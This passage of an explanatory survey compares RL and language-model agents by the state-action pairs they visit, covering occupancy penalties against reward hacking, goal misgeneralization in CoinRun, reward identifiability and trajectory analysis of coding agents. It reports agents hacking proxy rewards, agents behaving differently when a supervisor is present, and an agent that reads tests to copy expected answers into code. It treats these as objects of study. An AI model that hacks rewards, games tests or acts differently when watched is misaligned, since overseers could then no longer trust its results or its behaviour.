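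The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with chi-squared penalties. Higher is better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action penalty | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, state occupancy penalty | −54.7 | −10.68 | −2.18 | 9.07 |
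| Proxy, state-action occupancy penalty | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent hacked its proxy. In the glucose test, the agent trained with the action penalty performed about as well as the trusted policy, while the agent trained with the state-action occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The reason is the same as in the corridor example, where a 1% difference in action probabilities gradually took the careless agent somewhere else. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has action probabilities close to the trusted policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

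Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on action probabilities has this weakness. For each such penalty, they construct an environment where some policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the trusted policy. In their construction, that policy doubles a small probability of leaving a good state for a bad one.

The theorem also holds for states alone if neither reward depends on the action. In the pandemic test, comparing states alone did better than comparing state-action pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues do not explain why, but the state-action penalty may also have discouraged harmless changes in the lockdown rules. In traffic, the state-only penalty barely improved on the trusted policy, so neither version is always better. Even the better pandemic result achieved only about 16% of the possible improvement.

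These are also the results for the best penalty weights, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who has only a proxy can't choose weights this way. In the glucose test, only three of the seven weights for the state-action penalty beat the trusted policy. The largest weight gave −113.3, although the theorem implies that an exact solution with that weight would do no worse than −72.6. The training procedure only approximates that solution, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this bound for agents trained this way.

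### Improvement also leads to new pairs

In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, examined whether an occupancy penalty could pick out the right policy at all. They used four grid worlds, each with a safe version in which the hack is impossible:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom pays five points whenever the agent triggers it.
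- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent loses points for using it only if a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should deliver diamonds, but a switch makes rocks pay ten times as much as diamonds.

For each game and seed, the researchers trained three policies. The frozen policy learned in the safe version and then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the observed reward in the full game, and the intended policy learned from the true reward in the same game. The researchers scored each policy by its observed return minus λ times its divergence from the frozen policy, then checked whether some positive λ gave the intended policy the highest score.

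A little algebra shows what this requires. Let G be a policy's gain in observed return over the frozen policy and D its divergence from it, with subscripts I for intended and H for hacking. The intended policy beats the frozen one if λ < G_I/D_I, and it beats the hacking one if λ(D_H − D_I) > G_H − G_I. If the hacking policy earns the higher observed return, as it usually does, a weight that meets both conditions exists exactly when

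$$\frac{G_I}{D_I}>\frac{G_H}{D_H}.$$

The intended policy has to gain more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy. Suppose the intended policy gains 2 points at a divergence of 1, while the hacking policy gains 10 points at a divergence of 2. The weight on divergence must be below 2 to permit the intended improvement and above 8 to make the hacking policy score lower than the intended one, so no weight works. If the hacking policy's divergence were 6, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work.

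The next table shows the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The researchers turned learned action values into two kinds of policy. Softmax policies choose an action more often the higher its value, and near-greedy policies take the highest-valued action except for 5% random exploration.

| Policy type and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
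|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, Kullback–Leibler | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, Kullback–Leibler | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no seed had a suitable weight. The divergence penalty fails because real improvement also takes the agent to new pairs. In the full version of Box Moving, for example, the agent can earn more without hacking by alternating between two cells that both push the box up, and the penalty discourages this as well as the hack. Absent Supervisor may be easier because the supervisor is always present in the safe version. The frozen policy can already have learned to avoid the forbidden cell, so the intended policy differs little from it.

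The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Opryshko and colleagues rank three finished policies and don't train any agent with the penalty. Training with the penalty might produce a fourth policy that improves on the frozen one without hacking, and the theorem guarantees only that this policy will do no worse than the trusted one.

The choice of trusted policy also matters. For the tomato-watering game that both studies include, Laidlaw and colleagues trained their trusted policy on the true reward and then added 10% random actions, so an agent could improve by dropping the random actions, without visiting anything new. The frozen policy in the other study had never trained in the full game. An occupancy penalty is therefore most promising when the trusted policy already does the right things but not consistently enough.

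Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that judges a new experience by how training on it would change the agent, not by how unfamiliar it is. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, their program trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower by the agent's current estimates of reward and value. In tests on four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. The method also needs initial data free of reward hacks, and it can't reject a hack that already scores well by the agent's estimates.

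### Identical visits, different goals

Comparing visits can also fail to distinguish agents with different goals. The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left end of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the right end.

An agent that seeks the coin and one that just runs to the right can make exactly the same moves and earn the same return while the coin is at the right end. When they do, their set difference and total variation distance are zero, and they agree on every action in the states they visit. More data from these levels won't help, because the agents behave identically there.

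In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the right end, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Reward hacking is a different problem because it starts from a faulty reward, while the reward in CoinRun was correct throughout.

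Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study with 100,000 training levels, an ordinary agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come only from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated a baseline for how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline would predict.

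A small change in training visits can greatly change the goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to seek it. If levels are equally long and two agents behave alike in the other 98%, the total variation distance between their training visits is at most 0.02. An analyst could easily dismiss such a small difference, even though it includes all the experience from which one of the agents learned to seek the coin.

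The extra variety doesn't have to cover every possible position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in it. Agents in other games needed more variety. In a maze where the agent looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

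### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

CoinRun illustrates a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that several reward functions often fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited. If an agent acts optimally, its visits are consistent with any rewards in the states it never enters, as long as those rewards don't make it worthwhile to leave its usual route.

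On the three-by-three board, the right-first agent never enters the bottom left square. Its route is optimal whether that square has no special reward or entering it loses the agent 1,000 points, so the agent's record is the same in both cases. If the square held a prize, the right-first route would no longer be optimal, because the down-first route would pass through the square and score higher.

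Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. In tasks that never end, adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, does not change which behaviour is best in any environment. No experiment can distinguish such rewards, but this ambiguity is harmless. The ambiguity matters when different rewards lead to the same best behaviour in the observed environment but different best behaviour elsewhere. New environments can distinguish these rewards.

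Any behaviour is optimal for an agent whose reward is zero everywhere, so the state-action pairs that an agent visits can't prove it has a goal.

### What the visits leave open

CoinRun also shows that visits don't reveal how an agent produces its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated the value of each state. The estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. To find out what the agents were heading for, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agents reached the wall, they went through it and kept moving right, even though their value estimates were highest just before it. The two parts had learned different things, which no log from the ordinary levels could have shown.

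An agent's visits also can't show what it would do in states it has not entered. Researchers can place the agent in such states, as in the relay experiments with walking robots, but this only partly answers the question, because its behavior there may reflect confusion rather than a goal.

Agents can also behave differently when someone is watching. In Absent Supervisor, one agent might always avoid the forbidden cell while another avoids it only under supervision. If every test includes the supervisor, their logs will be the same. Running each agent with and without the supervisor separates them. The rule for matching states has to ignore the supervisor, because otherwise every state logged with the supervisor would differ from every state logged without it. This test works only if the analyst knows what the agent uses as a sign of supervision and can remove it.

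### Changing the environment to separate goals

The most useful follow-up is to find environments in which the candidate goals call for different visits, then compare again. For CoinRun, three candidates lead to these predictions:

| Environment | Seek the coin | Go to the end wall | Keep moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall | Ends at the wall | Ends at the wall | Ends at the wall |
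| Coin off the direct route | Turns aside for the coin | Ends at the wall | Ends at the wall |
| Coin off the direct route, passable wall | Turns aside for the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall |

Only the last environment separates all three candidates.

Not every change is informative. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the right-first agent on the small board seeks the goal or just the bottom right corner. If the goal moves to the middle right square, the agent goes right, right, down in either case and the episode ends, so the visits are identical. If the goal moves to the bottom left square, a goal-seeking agent goes down twice, while a corner-seeking agent goes right, right, down, down, so their visits have no state-action pairs in common.

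To apply this to a trained agent, an analyst can train reference agents, each with one candidate goal as its reward, and run them in the changed environment. The candidate that fits best is the one whose reference agent has the smallest occupancy distance from the agent under test. The sampling floor shows how much of any distance is due to chance. If the agent under test is far from every reference agent, the list of candidates is probably incomplete or the agent doesn't know how to act in the changed environment.

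Amin and Singh show that well-chosen environments can reveal an agent's rewards efficiently. An experimenter who can decide where every action leads can build one environment that offers the agent direct choices between many pairs of states. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the most rewarding state, so 1,024 states need ten rounds. The same method finds the least rewarding state. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in a given state and a gamble between the best and worst states. Changing the odds in each round halves the uncertainty about that state's reward, so seven rounds locate it to within 1% of the full range.

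Few experimenters have that much control. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh repeatedly choose the one that would rule out the most candidate rewards if the agent responded in the least informative way. They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single environment, even the best of the many methods they tried was off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

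These results assume that the agent acts optimally, but trained agents often don't. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that act partly at random because their objective rewards randomness. For such agents, behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. Recovering the reward this way still requires accurate action probabilities and an agent that fits the assumed model.

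After the environment changes, an analyst also has to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, since both can produce unusual visits and a low return. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to do this on a small grid. They calculated how likely a route would be if the agent were heading for a particular square, averaged over every possible destination, and compared this with the route's likelihood under a fixed rule with no destination. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that got stuck after starting from a new square. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where an analyst can instead check whether the agent still handles obstacles as well as it did before the change.

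## Comparing agents built on language models

A language model can also serve as an agent when a program called a harness gives it a task and tools, such as a search engine or a command line. The harness runs each tool call the model writes, then adds the result to the text the model reads next. The action is what the model writes, and the state is everything it has read and written so far. Such a state almost never occurs twice, so an analyst has to choose a coarser unit than the full state before comparing two agents.

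### Why full histories almost never match

Suppose two runs start from the same task and, while their histories are identical, write the same text at each step with probability ½. They share their first state-action pair with probability ½, their second with probability ¼, and so on. After the first difference no later pair can match, because each history contains all the earlier steps. The expected number of shared pairs is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which approaches 1 as the runs get longer. Two runs of 30 steps would share about one of 59 distinct pairs, a set difference of 98%.

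Two runs of the same agent diverge just as easily. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and measured how often pairs of runs took the same actions. For Llama, agreement fell from 38% at the first step to 13% at the third. Even when a model always picks its most probable next word, floating-point precision and differences in hardware can change what it writes (*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, 2026). Comparing two such agents therefore requires several runs of each to measure the sampling floor.

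### Two agents that fix the same bug

In a made-up example, two coding agents have to repair a function that crashes when someone leaves a date blank.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for the function's name | Runs the date tests, which fail |
| 2 | Reads the first 80 lines of dates.py | Reads all of dates.py |
| 3 | Edits dates.py with a Python script | Reads all of calendar.py |
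| 4 | Runs the date tests in quiet mode, and they pass | Edits dates.py with a shell command |
| 5 | | Runs the date tests, which pass |

If both edits leave identical code, the set difference depends on the unit as follows:

| Unit | In either record | In both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history and action | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Exact command | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Type of action and its target | 5 | 3 | 40% |
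| Files read | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| State of the code, type of action and target | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Tasks solved | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Comparing exact commands makes agents look different even when they do the same thing, such as when one runs the date tests with a quiet setting and another runs them without it. Recording the type of each action and its target fixes this. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses nine types of action, with targets such as a file path or a search query. For a web agent, the equivalent of the files read would be the pages opened.

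Comparing only type and target treats agent B's two test runs as the same, although the first reproduces the bug and the second checks the repair. Adding the state of the code separates them again, but can be too strict. If both repairs worked but left slightly different code, the final test runs would no longer match, and the difference would rise from 50% to 71%.

None of these sets records the order of the steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares sequences of tool names by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other, and dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence. Turning "search, read, edit, test" into "test, read, read, edit, test" takes one replacement and one insertion, so the difference is 2/5 and the similarity is 0.6.

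### Comparing choices in the same situation

*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest equivalent to comparing state-action pairs. It runs an agent ten times on a task and merges equivalent states from different runs. A state combines the environment's current situation with a summary of what the agent has learned so far. The summary matters because an agent that has already looked in a drawer is in a different position from one that hasn't, even if both stand at the same counter.

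At each state v, the measure S_v is the share of pairs of runs that take the same action there. In one task from ALFWorld, where agents do household chores through text commands, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. At the start, the agent looked around in five runs and went straight to a countertop in the other five. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 agree, so S_v is 0.44. In all ten runs, the agent later reached a second countertop and took the same actions from there. The runs therefore differed only in the search for the saltshaker. A comparison by step number would have made this harder to see, because the runs reached the second countertop after different numbers of steps.

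An overall score weights each state by the number of runs that visited it:

$$S_G=\frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\text{total number of actions in all runs}}.$$

Here n_v is the number of runs that visited state v, and S_v is zero if only one run did. A low score can therefore mean that the runs chose differently in the same states or that they rarely reached the same states. An analyst should report these two effects separately, as with other agents. To compare two agents, one could merge their runs into one graph and compute S_v only from pairs containing one run from each agent.

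Ma and colleagues used the score to predict whether an agent would succeed in at least half of its runs. Across three models and three sets of tasks, a task the agent could do scored higher than one it couldn't about 81% of the time, compared with 73% for the best measure that ignored states. The predictions were weakest in WebShop, a simulated online shop, possibly because the agent searches, clicks on a product, chooses options and buys in both good and bad runs.

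The matching rule for actions had a smaller effect. Ignoring the arguments of a command, so that "go to countertop 1" and "go to cabinet 3" count as the same, lowered the average from 81% to 79%. The drop was larger in ALFWorld, where "go to" makes up 41–60% of steps. In AppWorld, where agents use about 200 different functions, matching by function name alone did slightly better.

### Questions solved before and after training

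Comparing whole answers avoids having to match histories. In *The Invisible Leash?* (July 2025, since revised), Wu, Xuan and colleagues do this for models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They give the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts at each question, then sort the questions by which model got at least one verified answer.

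For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long training, the results were:

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Base model only | 175 |
| Trained model only | 48 |
| Neither | 793 |

The first three rows correspond to the three-way split of visited pairs and give a set difference of 8.5%. Wu and colleagues also compute a retention rate, the share of the base model's solved questions that the trained model still solves. Here it is 2,388/2,563, or 0.93. In each of six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained model lost more solved questions than it gained. Retention ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, and newly solved questions made up at most 2% of those the trained model solved.

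The trained models were nevertheless better on a single attempt. On questions about the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model solved 4%. After 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL had solved 30% and the base model had solved 40%.

Two models can also solve the same number of questions but not the same ones. On one set of logic and language questions, a base model and its trained version each solved 12, but only ten of these were the same. Their set difference was 4 out of the 14 questions that at least one of them solved, or 29%.

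### What "never reached" means

A question counts as never solved if the model fails every attempt in a limited sample. Such a sample can miss rare successes, just as a short log misses rare state-action pairs. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 attempts in a row. With no success in 1,024 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still about 0.3%, and with none in 8,192 it is about 0.04%. A "lost" question may therefore be one the model still solves, but less often. Wu and colleagues define their categories by a sampling budget because, they note, a language model without special restrictions gives every possible answer some probability.

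If one model were tested twice, chance would produce some gains and losses, but equally many of each on average. ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains are much too uneven to be explained by chance. Phi4-Reason-Plus, a model with 14 billion parameters, had 23 losses and 16 gains, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

With so many attempts, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. If it reaches the right number of legs through faulty reasoning once in 2,000 attempts, the question has a 40% chance of counting as solved after 1,024 attempts. On maths questions, ProRL's answers varied less than the base model's, so it may have fewer chances to guess correctly, and some of its losses may be on questions that the base model solved only by guessing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may accept a right answer without examining the reasoning, and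 that even rare false acceptances can affect the results when there are many attempts.

Comparing solved questions also gives less detail than comparing visits. A question goes in the "both" row even if the two models solved it by entirely different methods, just as the right-first and down-first agents reach the same goal by different routes. If neither model solves a question, the split doesn't show how far each one got.

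### Does the training add abilities?

The results above suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at questions it could already solve. Several of the same researchers review evidence for and against this in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Gaps between base and trained models often shrink when both get the same number of attempts. But ProRL's developers report solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce, especially on tasks where the base model was weak. Other researchers gave extra reward for correct proofs that the model was unlikely to generate, which widened the range of theorems it could prove. Gains can also look larger when a test requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

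Wu and colleagues' data partly support the optimists. An earlier version of ProRL kept its lead over the base model on three types of puzzle, up to the largest number of attempts shown. The number of questions a model loses also depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, using the same base model and dataset for both. On the Minerva maths questions, with 256 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model gained 28 questions and lost 18, while the reinforcement-trained model gained 12 and lost 34.

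For agents that use tools, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report the opposite pattern. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool, and gave each version 64 attempts with up to five rounds of search. There were 100 test questions of each type:

| Type of question | Base model only | Trained model only |
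|---|---|---|
| Maths, without the tool | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 1 | 5 |
| Second search depends on the first | 1 | 5 |

The trained model's lead on the last type grew with the number of attempts, but its lead in the leg-counting task disappeared. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions reduced the number solved from 77 to 73, while reinforcement learning raised it to 81. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can add abilities when a task requires an agent to combine several steps.

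These counts are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. Combining both types of search question gives 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. 64 attempts may also be too few, since Wu and colleagues gave their models a thousand or more in their main comparisons. Both studies may be right about their own tasks, but neither tested models close to the size of today's strongest ones.

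### Rewarding first visits

The state-action pairs that these agents visit can also help to train them. Common training methods run an agent several times on a task and reinforce the runs that scored above average. If all the runs fail, none is above average and the agent learns nothing from them. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

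Their method then ranks the failed runs by coverage:

$$P=\frac{D-1}{T},$$

where D is the number of distinct observations in a run and T is its number of steps. The 1 accounts for the observation with which every run begins. A run of 20 steps with nine distinct observations scores 0.4, while one that keeps opening and closing the same drawer might score 0.1. The score ignores actions, and it counts as new anything the agent has not yet seen in that run, even if other runs have.

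In ALFWorld, adding this score raised the success rate of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 86.7% to 92.2% with one training method and from 92.8% to 95.7% with another. With a third method, the rate rose only from 72.8% to 74.5%, well within the variation between seeds. Shuffling the scores between runs lowered the success rate with the first method to 78.1%, so the benefit depends on rewarding the runs in which the agent saw more.

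However, coverage did not show which failed runs were closer to success. Yang and colleagues took 246 pairs of failed runs and let each run continue for 25 more steps. The run with higher coverage then succeeded in 11 pairs (4.47%), and the other run in 8 (3.25%). An agent can see many rooms and still end up in the wrong one with the wrong object. Using the coverage score even when some runs succeeded lowered the third method's success rate to 68.3%, perhaps because a quick success can have lower coverage than a long, wandering failure.

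### What trajectories add to a pass rate

Coding agents usually get a single score, the percentage of tasks whose tests they pass. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) examined 143,209 recorded runs for differences that this score doesn't show. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had pass rates within one percentage point, then compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of test runs.

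All 60 pairs of agents differed on at least two of the measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To check how much of this was due to chance, the researchers split each agent's runs into two halves and compared the halves. They differed on at least three measures in only 0.8% of cases. The agents in a pair may have solved different tasks, though, which could account for part of the difference between them.

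Three case studies remove that doubt by using tasks that both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved in all five runs. On one of them, Opus took 62.4 actions on average and ran tests 12.4 times, while Sol took 15.0 actions and ran tests 3.4 times. Some of this gap comes from how much each command does. On another task, Sol read up to 800 lines of a file with one command, while Opus made many narrow searches, so counting actions exaggerates the difference in what the two agents saw.

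Web agents with similar pass rates can also behave differently. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), several small agents succeeded on 34–37% of tasks. One of them, Fara, took fewer steps than the other small agents and saw a smaller share of the relevant information than any other agent tested. Another, UI-TARS, was good at finding information but poor at acting on it. The two would need different improvements.

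These differences come from the model and harness together. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, ran one model in three harnesses on about 3,000 command-line tasks. The model solved 759 tasks in at least one harness, 308 in all three, and 288 in exactly one. Chance probably explains some of the variation between harnesses, because many tasks had only one or two runs per harness and a repeat run in the same harness would also solve some new tasks.

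Differences between trajectories are harder to link to success. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent. But hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared different agents on the same task and found that those that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

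The files an agent opens are not much better as a guide to whether it solves the task. Shu and colleagues recorded 2,500 runs from five combinations of model and harness. Depending on the combination, 98–100% of runs opened a file that the official repair changes, and 92–96% edited one, but only 64–78% solved the task. With GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, the choice of files differed noticeably in 95% of cases where one run failed and the other succeeded. It also differed in 93% of all comparisons between those harnesses, so the difference is of little use in identifying failures. Recording which function an agent edits is more informative, because a run can edit the wrong part of the right file.

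### When one tool call has several purposes

Agent B ran the same tests twice for different reasons, and the state of the code was enough to distinguish the two cases, but often it isn't enough. One agent may open a test file to learn what the program should do, while another opens it to find the expected answers and write them into the code. Both records contain "read, test file" with the code in the same state. Their next edits would reveal the difference, but only if the analyst looks at what the edits contain. *AgentLens*, by Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), therefore labels the intent of each action from its context. It also compares runs with several successful solutions, so an agent doesn't look wrong merely for taking a different route from a single reference.

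Automatic labels can be wrong. Badertdinov and Golubev compared their labelling program's output with the majority label from six language models on 500 actions. The two matched 82.4% of the time on the type of action, but only 68.8% of the time on whether an action created, edited or deleted a file. Small differences between agents on measures that depend on these labels could come from labelling errors.

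Some changes in an agent's behavior barely show in its tool calls. Zhai and colleagues found that their trained agent improved mainly in how it used the information it retrieved, and less in what it searched for. Two runs could make the same searches and retrieve the same paragraphs but give different answers. An analyst can detect this kind of difference by giving both versions of the agent the same retrieved text and comparing their answers.
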